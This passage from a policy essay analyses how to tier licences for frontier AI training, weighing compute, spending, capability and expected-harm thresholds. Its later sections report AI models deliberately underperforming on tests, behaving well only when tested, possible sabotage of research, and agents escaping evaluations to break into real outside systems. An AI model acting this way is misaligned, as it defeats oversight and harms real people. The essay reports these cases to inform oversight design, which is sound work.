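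ControlAI has the same fear but would restrict systems by what they can do, so it could license large runs that MIRI would forbid. But a regulator may discover a prohibited capability only once the model has it. Bilge accepts that risk only inside one closely watched laboratory, as do Miotti and Wasil in their earlier work. The Frontier and Horizon rules focus more on what happens during a run and on the shock of a sudden jump when restrictions end.

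Belfield mainly wants governments to be sure that no company is carrying out a secret, unsafe or poorly guarded training run that could help people make cyber or biological weapons. A threshold that follows the frontier suits this purpose because the largest runs are the most likely to produce abilities that no government has yet seen. Such a threshold is a poor fit for MIRI's purpose, since a dangerous level of capability remains dangerous after the largest companies move past it.

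Stauffacher is also trying to prevent extreme harms, but he has to persuade states that mostly have no frontier developers and fear that a treaty will be used to hold them back. A very high threshold imposes almost no obligations on them. It also leaves a model like the one in the example entirely to national law, on the assumption that such a model can't cause the disasters the treaty is meant to prevent. Scholefield and colleagues leave that judgement to the institutes, which can wait for better evidence, but states would have to sign before knowing how many of their companies' runs the treaty covered.

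The choice of threshold depends mainly on whether one thinks training at the scale companies have already reached could become catastrophic with better methods, and whether governments could still stop a dangerous model after it appeared. Someone who thinks such training could become catastrophic and that governments could not stop the resulting model has good reason to want a ban that starts at a low threshold. Someone who disagrees on both points would think that ban sacrificed an enormous amount for little benefit. The specific figures have weaker support than the reasons for setting a limit. MIRI chose limits that would spare most household and personal computing, and Belfield adopted a figure that regulators were already using.

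Agreement between the US and Chinese governments matters for all of these designs and is essential to MIRI's, which gives each government a veto. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both. Even if they are right, the two governments would still have to choose between a limit that stops their leading companies now and one that those companies would rarely reach.

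## Compute and spending as tests for a tier

Governments would like to license AI development according to how dangerous it is, but they can measure training compute much more easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. For compute, the compromise depends on four claims: officials can estimate a run's compute before it starts, a large run is hard to hide, more compute generally produces a more capable model, and small developers rarely use enough to come under the rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the fullest recent defence of compute thresholds, with many qualifications.

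### Estimating a run and finding a hidden one

The claim about estimation holds up best. Besides using C ≈ 6ND, a developer can work from the hardware:

C = n × p × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each, t the training time and u the share of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 20% to 60%. If u is 40%, the ten thousand A100s in the earlier example would need about 48 weeks instead of 19. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a much more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

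The hardware method and the formula agree less well. Across 23 pairs of estimates, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This difference hardly matters far from a threshold, but a run estimated at 8 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could be 1.12 × 10^26 by the other, with a 10^26 threshold falling between them. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, here 9.5 × 10^25.

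Timing is a bigger problem for a licence than accuracy. The same study estimates that a developer is typically sure of the size of its final pre-training run only a few weeks before it begins. That is enough time for a developer to notify an authority. If the authority had to approve the run, either it would need to finish its review in those weeks or developers would have to settle their plans much earlier than they do now.

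Larger training runs are harder to hide. xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 H100 chips in 2024, which would be very difficult to conceal. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The same number of H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 weeks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks and strengthening whatever earns a reward, may make concealment easier. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer parameter updates between devices, so a developer can more easily spread it over several sites.

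Cloud companies' usage records could expose a false declaration. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. They would also compare each model's test scores with its reported compute, since an unusually good model may have used more compute than its developer reported. They concede that comprehensive checking is probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements, so a treaty would have to create many of the means of detecting large runs.

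### What compute predicts

The link between compute and capability matters most, and it has weakened. It is still strong for pre-training. In a comparison of 231 language models, those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next token. But compute only weakly predicts average scores across many tasks, and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one of them. This is a problem if the concern is a single task, such as designing a pathogen.

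The best-known counterexamples came from OpenAI. In September 2024 it released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller model that could still beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that California's vetoed bill, which had a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. o3-mini, another small model, later matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. In an experiment that Erben and colleagues report, a model with only 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a standard mathematics test after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training.

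Sara Hooker, an early critic, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) had described the idea that training compute determines capability as false at the frontier. That seems right, but few defenders of the thresholds claim that compute determines capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues only that compute is the most suitable way to pick out models for further scrutiny, and that regulators shouldn't use it alone to choose safety measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to drop compute as the main trigger, admit that nobody has come up with a model property that works better as a proxy.

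*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute is too imperfect a proxy for risk to determine when a risky activity may go ahead. An authority could still use compute to decide who must apply for a licence, then judge each application on other evidence. A compute cap prohibits anything above the limit without considering that evidence.

The claim about small developers is true for now. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. But as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms, so California's legislators added a condition that training must also cost more than $100 million. It was hard to predict how many models a threshold would soon cover. Erben and colleagues' projections for the number above 10^25 FLOP, at dates up to August 2026,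 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a treaty sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because its drafters think dangerous abilities begin there. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a developer needs only

C(t) = 10^26 / r^t

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
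|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |

The 2.5-fold rate is the earlier estimate that efficiency doubles every nine months. The other two rates assume faster progress. After three years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 13. At the sixfold rate, the run would fall below even the 10^24 FLOP threshold for MIRI's proposed ban.

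It is hard to know which rate of efficiency improvement to plan for. Erben and colleagues call experiments on efficiency at frontier scale prohibitively expensive, and say that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. A threshold that followed the average rate could still be badly wrong in the year of a breakthrough.

Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, to keep up with more efficient training, would catch the efficient new runs but also inefficient ones that use the same compute to make much weaker models. If the scheme also covered finished models, it would include many old ones unless the rules exempted models built before a certain date. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower a threshold only as a last resort. They would raise the EU's figure to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That suits a regulator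 with few staff but, like Belfield's rising threshold, it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger.

### Where the count misplaces a model

Five kinds of development would cause trouble for a scheme that requires registration above 10^25 FLOP and a licence above 10^26, and counts only the compute of each run.

**Distillation.** Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distilling a large teacher model into a small student can save up to about ten times the compute. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 needs only registration, though it may have most of the teacher's abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos would either put the student in the teacher's tier or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. If the teacher has ten times the student's N parameters and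 processes all D tokens of the student's training text, running it takes 2 × 10N × D = 20ND operations, compared with 6ND to train the student. This raises the total to 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the licence threshold. Aguirre's rule also counts the teacher's training, which puts the total well above the threshold. But that rule would also require a licence for a harmless translation tool distilled from the same teacher, and a developer who uses the teacher through a paid online service may not know how much compute its training took.

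**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** DeepSeek spent roughly a fifth of its R1 model's compute on post-training and got disproportionately large gains in reasoning. With the same proportions, a base model of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would finish at about 8.8 × 10^25 and stay in the registration tier, even though its abilities would have changed more than the extra compute suggests. A careless count could also miss most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each practice move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning steps would omit more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include the practice games because the games depend on the model's current state. However, unless the authority asks, they would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together make up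 less than 20% of the total, which is close to the share DeepSeek spent on R1's post-training.

By Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP of inference compute per request. If its operator allows a thousand times as much, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best, the model can perform like one trained with about a hundred times the compute. The scheme would put this model in no tier, while their proposed adjustment would count it as a 10^26 FLOP model, right at the licence threshold. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, but it would make a model's tier depend on a setting that the operator can change in an afternoon, long after it is too late to license the training. Controls at the point of use might help. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 such mechanisms already have a commercial technical basis, but rates none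 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is a serious gap for a treaty between states.

**Fine-tuning of open weights.** Suppose the example company publishes its model, and someone else fine-tunes it with 1% of the original compute, 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning falls outside both tiers unless the original training is counted too, in which case it needs registration, as does every hobbyist's version. Llama alone had more than 80,000 of these by the end of 2024. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a third of the original compute, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields. Pistillo and Villalobos prefer 15%, because they calculate from scaling data that a reliably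 detectable improvement in general performance takes 14.4% more compute. Both thresholds can miss fine-tuning that only removes a model's safeguards or teaches it one dangerous subject, which can take far less compute.

A developer can keep each training run in a lower tier by splitting one project into several runs. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, declares it finished, then resumes with another 9 × 10^25. Each run needs only registration, though the final model has had 1.8 × 10^26. Splitting a project into parallel runs is harder to deal with. If a developer trains ten specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one system, no run reaches any tier. Erben and colleagues would generally count only the largest component, because they think combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have, but they admit that developers could hide compute this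 way. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less willing to assume that dozens of small models working together are safer than a single large one. The components' total compute could still greatly overstate what the system can do, so in this case the authority would learn more from testing the assembled system than from any method of counting its compute.

### Classifying the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by regulating companies. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example. A law could also use spending on compute instead of research and development spending.

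They argue that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A developer could hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or combine several models in a dangerous way that tests of each one would not reveal. Rules for the whole firm can cover all of these risks, and nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The set of leading companies also changes more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often.

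A spending test would cover a retailer that spends $1.5 billion a year, mostly on staff and data, to develop a general shopping assistant. If the retailer never trains a model with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP, none of its models would need registration under the compute scheme. Covering a firm that size by mistake is tolerable if coverage only means regular disclosures and a security review. If coverage means permission before each training run, the authority would spend its time approving runs that don't need review. It would need a further test, most obviously compute, to pick out the runs that do.

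A firm of thirty people could spend $20 million fine-tuning an open model into an expert assistant for virus design. That is a fiftieth of the trigger amount, so the rules wouldn't apply to the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this kind of objection themselves. They write that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest firms would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no "very good answer" for the rest.

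Spending would also be harder than compute to compare across borders. A billion dollars pays for more researchers in some countries than in others, and a state laboratory with free chips and electricity might report a small budget. A treaty could value such resources at market prices, but governments would argue over the prices.

The spending test is therefore a better trigger for registering or licensing a developer than for licensing a particular run. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss mixed triggers, such as one that covers any company that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or spends above a set amount. This rule would cover both an efficient laboratory with one huge run and a rich one with many small runs, but it would still not cover the virus-design firm.

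### Staying just below the line

A developer whose run comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could report less than 10^26 in several ways. It could choose the estimation method that gives the lower figure. If the law excluded minor techniques, it could classify just under 20% of the work as minor and report about 9.6 × 10^25. It could also move some work into generating synthetic data, which Erben and colleagues would mostly leave out, although the EU's AI Act counts it. Regulators who suspected any of this would have to audit the company's training practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such audits to burden both sides without making anyone safer.

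Aggregation rules prevent the simplest forms of evasion. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), the EU treats any later development of a model by its original provider, or on that provider's behalf, as part of the same model. The developer that trained in two stages would have to add together the compute used in both. But if it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a nominally independent partner added 2.7 × 10^25, the partner would stay under the one-third threshold while the model passed 10^26. Whether the two amounts were combined would depend on whether the partner was acting on the developer's behalf. A firm could similarly divide its research budget among subsidiaries to stay under a spending threshold. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be easy to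 notice in an industry with so few frontier firms.

Regular updates make a threshold harder to plan around, but they can create new loopholes. One option in the Erben study is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. If a leading company disclosed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and none of its projects below that level would be covered. The study warns that companies might time their disclosures to take advantage of this.

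Another option is to let the regulator override the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be classified this way, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

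A licensing authority would need to use this power before training, by calling in a planned run below the threshold. Companies would lose some of the certainty that a fixed threshold gives them. In an international scheme, a government could also use the power to delay a foreign company or spare a domestic one, so states would probably insist on written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal.

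## Capability and expected harm as tests for a tier

An authority that overrides a compute threshold needs other evidence that a model is dangerous. It can test capability, or what the model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. It can test propensity, or how the model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. Or it can estimate expected harm, which combines the likelihood and size of each kind of damage after allowing for safeguards and for who can use the model. Company policies mostly use capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability as an indirect proxy for risk, though more direct than compute.

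### One model, three rankings

Suppose the example company finishes its model and tests it on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. The model completes all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. That equals the best result for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, so the company's model ranks near the top on capability. But in thousands of ordinary tasks it never attacks anything unless instructed to, so it ranks low on dangerous propensity.

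Its rank on expected harm depends on who can use it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give illustrative estimates of the extra cybercrime damage from a model as capable as Mythos Preview:

| Who can use the model | Extra damage per year (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 67.9 billion |
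| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.32 billion |
| The developer only | Less than 0.01 billion |

If the upper tier began at $1 billion of expected harm a year, the model would fall in that tier when offered to the public but below it when offered only to vetted customers.

These estimates cover harm from people who misuse the model, but not harm the model might cause by itself, such as by sabotaging its developer's research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, has a separate threshold for sabotage. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. A model kept in-house therefore ranks lowest for misuse but possibly highest for sabotage.

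### Tiers fixed in advance by expected harm

Caputo and colleagues wrote their memo on risk tiers for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in June 2025, after a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They propose setting the boundaries of each tier and the response to it before anyone classifies a system. A company would then know its obligations before it had a finished product and a commercial reason to dispute them.

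Each tier boundary would depend on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In the proposal's example, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm or a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious harm might be unacceptable. Under the proposal, governments and the public, rather than companies, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

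They would use numerical estimates wherever the evidence allows, and capability tests only as a last resort. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates, because attacks are common, victims often report them, and small harms from AI will probably appear before large ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, they would write scenarios and assign the top tier to a scenario that happens in full and lower tiers to partial versions.

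The proposal also adds a safety buffer to each boundary to match the likely measurement error. If a tier began at ten expected deaths a year and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, an authority would move a system into that tier at about 3.3 expected deaths a year. The buffers would be larger for higher tiers.

According to the memo, there is no good way yet to estimate the severity of a loss of control, and damage to fundamental rights will probably never fit a numerical scale. Companies also know too little about malicious groups to estimate misuse, so governments would have to supply that information. Benefits are even harder to measure, and the memo proposes leaving them out of the tiers for now.

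A more important difficulty for licensing is that, under the memo's approach, safeguards can move a system into a lower tier, although the tier is supposed to determine which safeguards the system needs. A company with weak filters could claim they were excellent, enter a low tier and avoid the inspection that would have exposed them. Caputo and colleagues suggest outside audits to check such claims. A simpler rule would be to assign the tier by the harm expected without safeguards, then use the harm that remains with them to decide whether to grant the licence.

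### The same ability at different companies

Two models in April 2026 show how much company thresholds differ. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High in cyber capability, introduced safeguards and started a restricted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack six times in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under it, and any precautions the company took were voluntary. The July 2026 version still has no cyber threshold.

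The table compares the rules at five companies. The entries for Meta and xAI come from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which describes their 2025 frameworks.

| Company and date of policy | Cyber threshold | Effect of completing the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High if the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets; Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided | Safeguards |
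| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Depends on a harm estimate |
| Meta, 2025 | Specified outcomes, such as automated attacks on hardened networks | Depends on whether the model makes an outcome possible |
| xAI, 2025 | None, only a basic policy of refusing harmful requests | None specified |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | None specified |

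The gap is wider at OpenAI's next level, Critical, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at that level in September 2026. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent cyber level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

The companies agree more about biology. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for giving significant help to people with limited expertise or resources. But this agreement on wording may not last. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher threshold, for novel weapons, could be read literally to cover help that "many models already" gave. It thought this reading missed the risk it cared about. By July it had changed the test to whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is probably closer to the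 real danger. But a company that needs a licence can't be allowed to rewrite a threshold it has arguably crossed, so a licensing authority would need its own procedure for correcting bad definitions.

### A proposed common minimum

To compare cyber thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into expected harm. For each type of attack,

E = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. The estimate for ransomware against large organisations starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that a model like Mythos Preview adds 10%. If 60% of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed, at $4 million each, the added damage is $12 billion. Ten such calculations produce the total of $67.9 billion for a public service.

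That total depends little on the model's ability to complete an attack. It falls to $55.9 billion for a model at GPT-5.5's level and to $49.9 billion for one that never completes the 32 steps. Most of the estimated damage comes from phishing, simple malware and similar crimes. With a boundary at $1 billion, all three models would be in the upper tier if offered as public services.

Restricting access to vetted customers has a far larger effect, cutting the estimate by a factor of about 200. But that factor depends on how well customer checks and other controls work, which the authors assumed rather than measured. They call these figures targets for audits. They also leave out the use of AI to defend against attacks. The calculation shows what an authority should measure, but it can't yet justify refusing a licence.

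Under the proposed minimum for cyber, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the 32-step attack even once, regardless of the dollar figures. The model would have 100 million tokens per attempt, standard software and a number of attempts set in advance. No model had done this before 2026. Higher thresholds would cover models that find unknown flaws or break into hardened networks by themselves.

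To keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But the interval it uses, Clopper–Pearson, meets that condition after even one success. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.95^10), but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty.

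The proposed threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or 43.6 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, which is below the threshold. Anthropic's own threshold requires only a doubling, but automation must plausibly be responsible. The proposal uses the least demanding of the companies' definitions so that every company could accept it. A treaty that copied this method would get agreement but set a weak standard. The test also measures acceleration only after it has happened, so it can't determine the tier of the run that produces it.

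They offer no minimum for biology because there are almost no sophisticated modern attacks from which to estimate success rates, and no single test covers the whole process, leaves room for better scores and has support from independent groups. Once experts have produced the missing estimates, the authors would look for a large increase, perhaps a doubling, in the overall chance of success. Models already help a lot with planning, so the increase would have to come from the stages that now depend on materials and practical skill.

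### Classifying a model before it exists

An authority that licenses training can't run any of these tests when it makes its first decision. It can use a forecast, test the model during training, or assume a higher tier until it has evidence for a lower one.

According to Caputo and colleagues, developers can predict a model's general ability reasonably well from a training run's compute, data and design, though reasoning methods and specialised biological models make this harder. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each limit. Perplexity should be easier to forecast than skill at a particular attack. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity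 values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. As a test for licensing, perplexity would have much the same weakness as compute.

At the realistic pace, the example run takes 48 weeks. The authority expects the finished model to fail the 32-step attack and puts the run in a lower tier. After every tenth of the run, or 4.8 weeks, the company tests a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). The checkpoint at 40% fails all ten attempts, but the one at 50%, in week 24, succeeds twice.

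If the tests take two weeks and training continues meanwhile, the authority learns the result in week 26. The last clean checkpoint was in week 19, so the company may have been training an upper-tier model with lower-tier security for almost seven weeks. The authority could let the run finish on its original terms, but then the boundary would have no effect. Stopping the run for a full review would leave ten thousand chips idle and show other developers that thorough testing can be expensive.

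A provisional tier is a better answer. The upper tier's security rules would apply from week 26, and training could continue only if the company could meet them immediately. A sensible company would therefore prepare for the upper tier before starting any run that might reach it. Caputo and colleagues would similarly use early forecasts to plan safeguards for later stages. Toh and Jain (2026) go further in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Under their scheme for access to AI, an authority can provisionally place a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing evidence of safety. Applied to training licences, this rule would probably put most of the largest runs in the upper tier from the first day.

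A buffer would give the authority earlier warning. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the attack six times. An authority that required upper-tier security at 16 steps would have acted one model sooner. The authority would still need to make allowances for checkpoints, because developers usually teach a model to use tools late in its development. A checkpoint might fail at 40% only because it hasn't had that training, so the company should briefly train a copy to use tools before each test.

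OpenAI went through a similar reclassification with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that after evaluations from the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out a Critical classification. OpenAI confirmed the classification 25 days later, on 1 September. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work in the meantime on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a licensing law would have to specify who decides how a model is handled while its classification is unresolved.

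### Why a test can give the wrong tier

Some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do badly on it, and Anthropic now warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. In Anthropic's trials of help with biological work, Claude Opus 4.5 raised participants' scores to 1.97 times the baseline, just under the company's warning level of two. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the newer model may have been worse at this, that the sample was small enough for chance to explain the difference, or that the model may have recognised the trial and underperformed. An authority that set a tier boundary at two could not tell from the scores alone which explanation was correct.

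Propensity is even harder to establish, because the behaviour that matters may be rare. If a model takes a dangerous unauthorised action once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing. In use, at a million tasks a day, the same model would take about 100 such actions daily. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass no matter how many tasks the authority used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company checks whether monitors can reliably spot bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions, and it watches frontier models after formal tests end.

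Results also depend on the test conditions. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the 32-step attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed three of ten attempts, half the later figure. On CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real software flaws, GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a subset with OpenAI's own testing software, while the best published score on the full set was about 20%. The two figures aren't comparable, which is a good reason for a treaty to specify the exact tasks, tools and token budget.

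Specifying the tests also creates a problem, because they become obsolete as models improve. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as a threshold because models already scored about 93%. Completions of the 32-step attack rose from none in February 2026 to six in ten attempts in April. Once every frontier model can complete it, the test will no longer help an authority distinguish between them.

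Anthropic has concluded that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument for safety instead. That fits the state of the science, but it gives up much of what Caputo and colleagues hoped to gain by settling things in advance. It also leaves more room for self-interest, and the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. A workable compromise is to fix the kinds of harm and the response to each tier by treaty, and let a technical body replace the tests as needed.

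### Using compute first and tests second

The most practical design uses compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide their tier. This spares the authority from testing thousands of small models. Toh and Jain propose a similar scheme, in which compute sets a minimum tier, tests of dangerous capabilities count most at the boundary of the top tier, and a system goes into the highest tier that any of the criteria indicates.

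Capability should carry the most weight in the second stage, because users can change a model's behaviour more easily than they can give it new expertise. Evidence of bad behaviour could raise a model's tier, but good behaviour in a test shouldn't lower it. Estimates of expected harm would be most useful afterwards, when the authority decides whether the public, vetted customers or only the developer may use the model.

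The compute threshold and the tests miss different models. Suppose developers build 50 dangerous models in a year, 40 of them above the threshold, and the tests correctly identify 90% of the dangerous models they cover. The authority finds 36 and misses 14. The tests wrongly clear four of those, and the other ten are never tested because they fall below the threshold. Even perfect tests would miss those ten, which might include small distilled models and narrow biological tools. The power to call in models below the threshold would help most if researchers, customers or intelligence agencies told the authority where to look.

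Placing a model in the highest tier indicated by any criterion misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. If an authority uses four independent tests and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, about 19% of harmless models will move up a tier (1 − 0.95^4). Developers should therefore be able to ask for a second test, preferably by a different team.

A correct classification can also become wrong after release, when someone finds a new way to get around the safeguards or builds better software for running the model as an agent. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping older models by their compute and data and retesting one from each group with the newest techniques. If the result puts a group in a higher tier, developers can restrict the models they host but not copies of published weights, so an open model needs a larger buffer than a hosted one.

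## What rises from tier to tier: permissions, proof and inspection

Once an authority has placed a training run or a model in a tier, the licence has to state which activities are permitted, what proof of safety the developer must supply, how the model must be secured, and how closely outsiders will inspect the work. Most designs raise all four together from one tier to the next, but they can also rise separately.

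The permitted activities are training, internal use, release through a hosted service, and publication of the weights. At each step more people can use the model and the developer has less power to take it back. The developer can delete a model that never left training and withdraw a hosted one, but it can't recall published weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that guarding particular copies of a published model has no value. A licence to publish would therefore end the developer's duty to secure the weights. It would also require the strongest proof of safety, because the model would have to be safe without monitoring or the option of withdrawal. A powerful model that only staff can use might need the tightest security.

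### Duties that begin before release

Incidents in 2026 show why training and internal use need their own licence conditions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents gained unauthorised internet access during training experiments in May. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Most of that activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

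Anthropic has reported four cases, the earliest in January, in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them only in July and August, by searching old records. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), mainly blamed a misconfigured test environment. By September the company had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and misread evidence that their targets were real. It wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

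Government evaluators have had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

A licence required only for release would have come too late for OpenAI's first escapes, and would never have applied to its research model. Other powerful models may also stay in-house. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractor chats took place over eleven months, and a release-only licence might not have covered them either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote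 to comply with Californian and EU law, covers internal models only "in some cases".

In all these evaluations, the models ran with weaker safeguards than public users get, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason, but it means the authority should license test environments too, including any run by an outside evaluator. The reported damage was limited, so the incidents are better evidence of when duties should begin than of how bad the harm could be.

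### Audits and safety cases

An audit is the easiest proof to supply. Auditors read the developer's records, question its staff and attack the model, either through its ordinary interface or with access to its inner workings. They can already do all of this for large neural networks. But auditors can report only the faults they find, so a model that passes may still have faults they missed.

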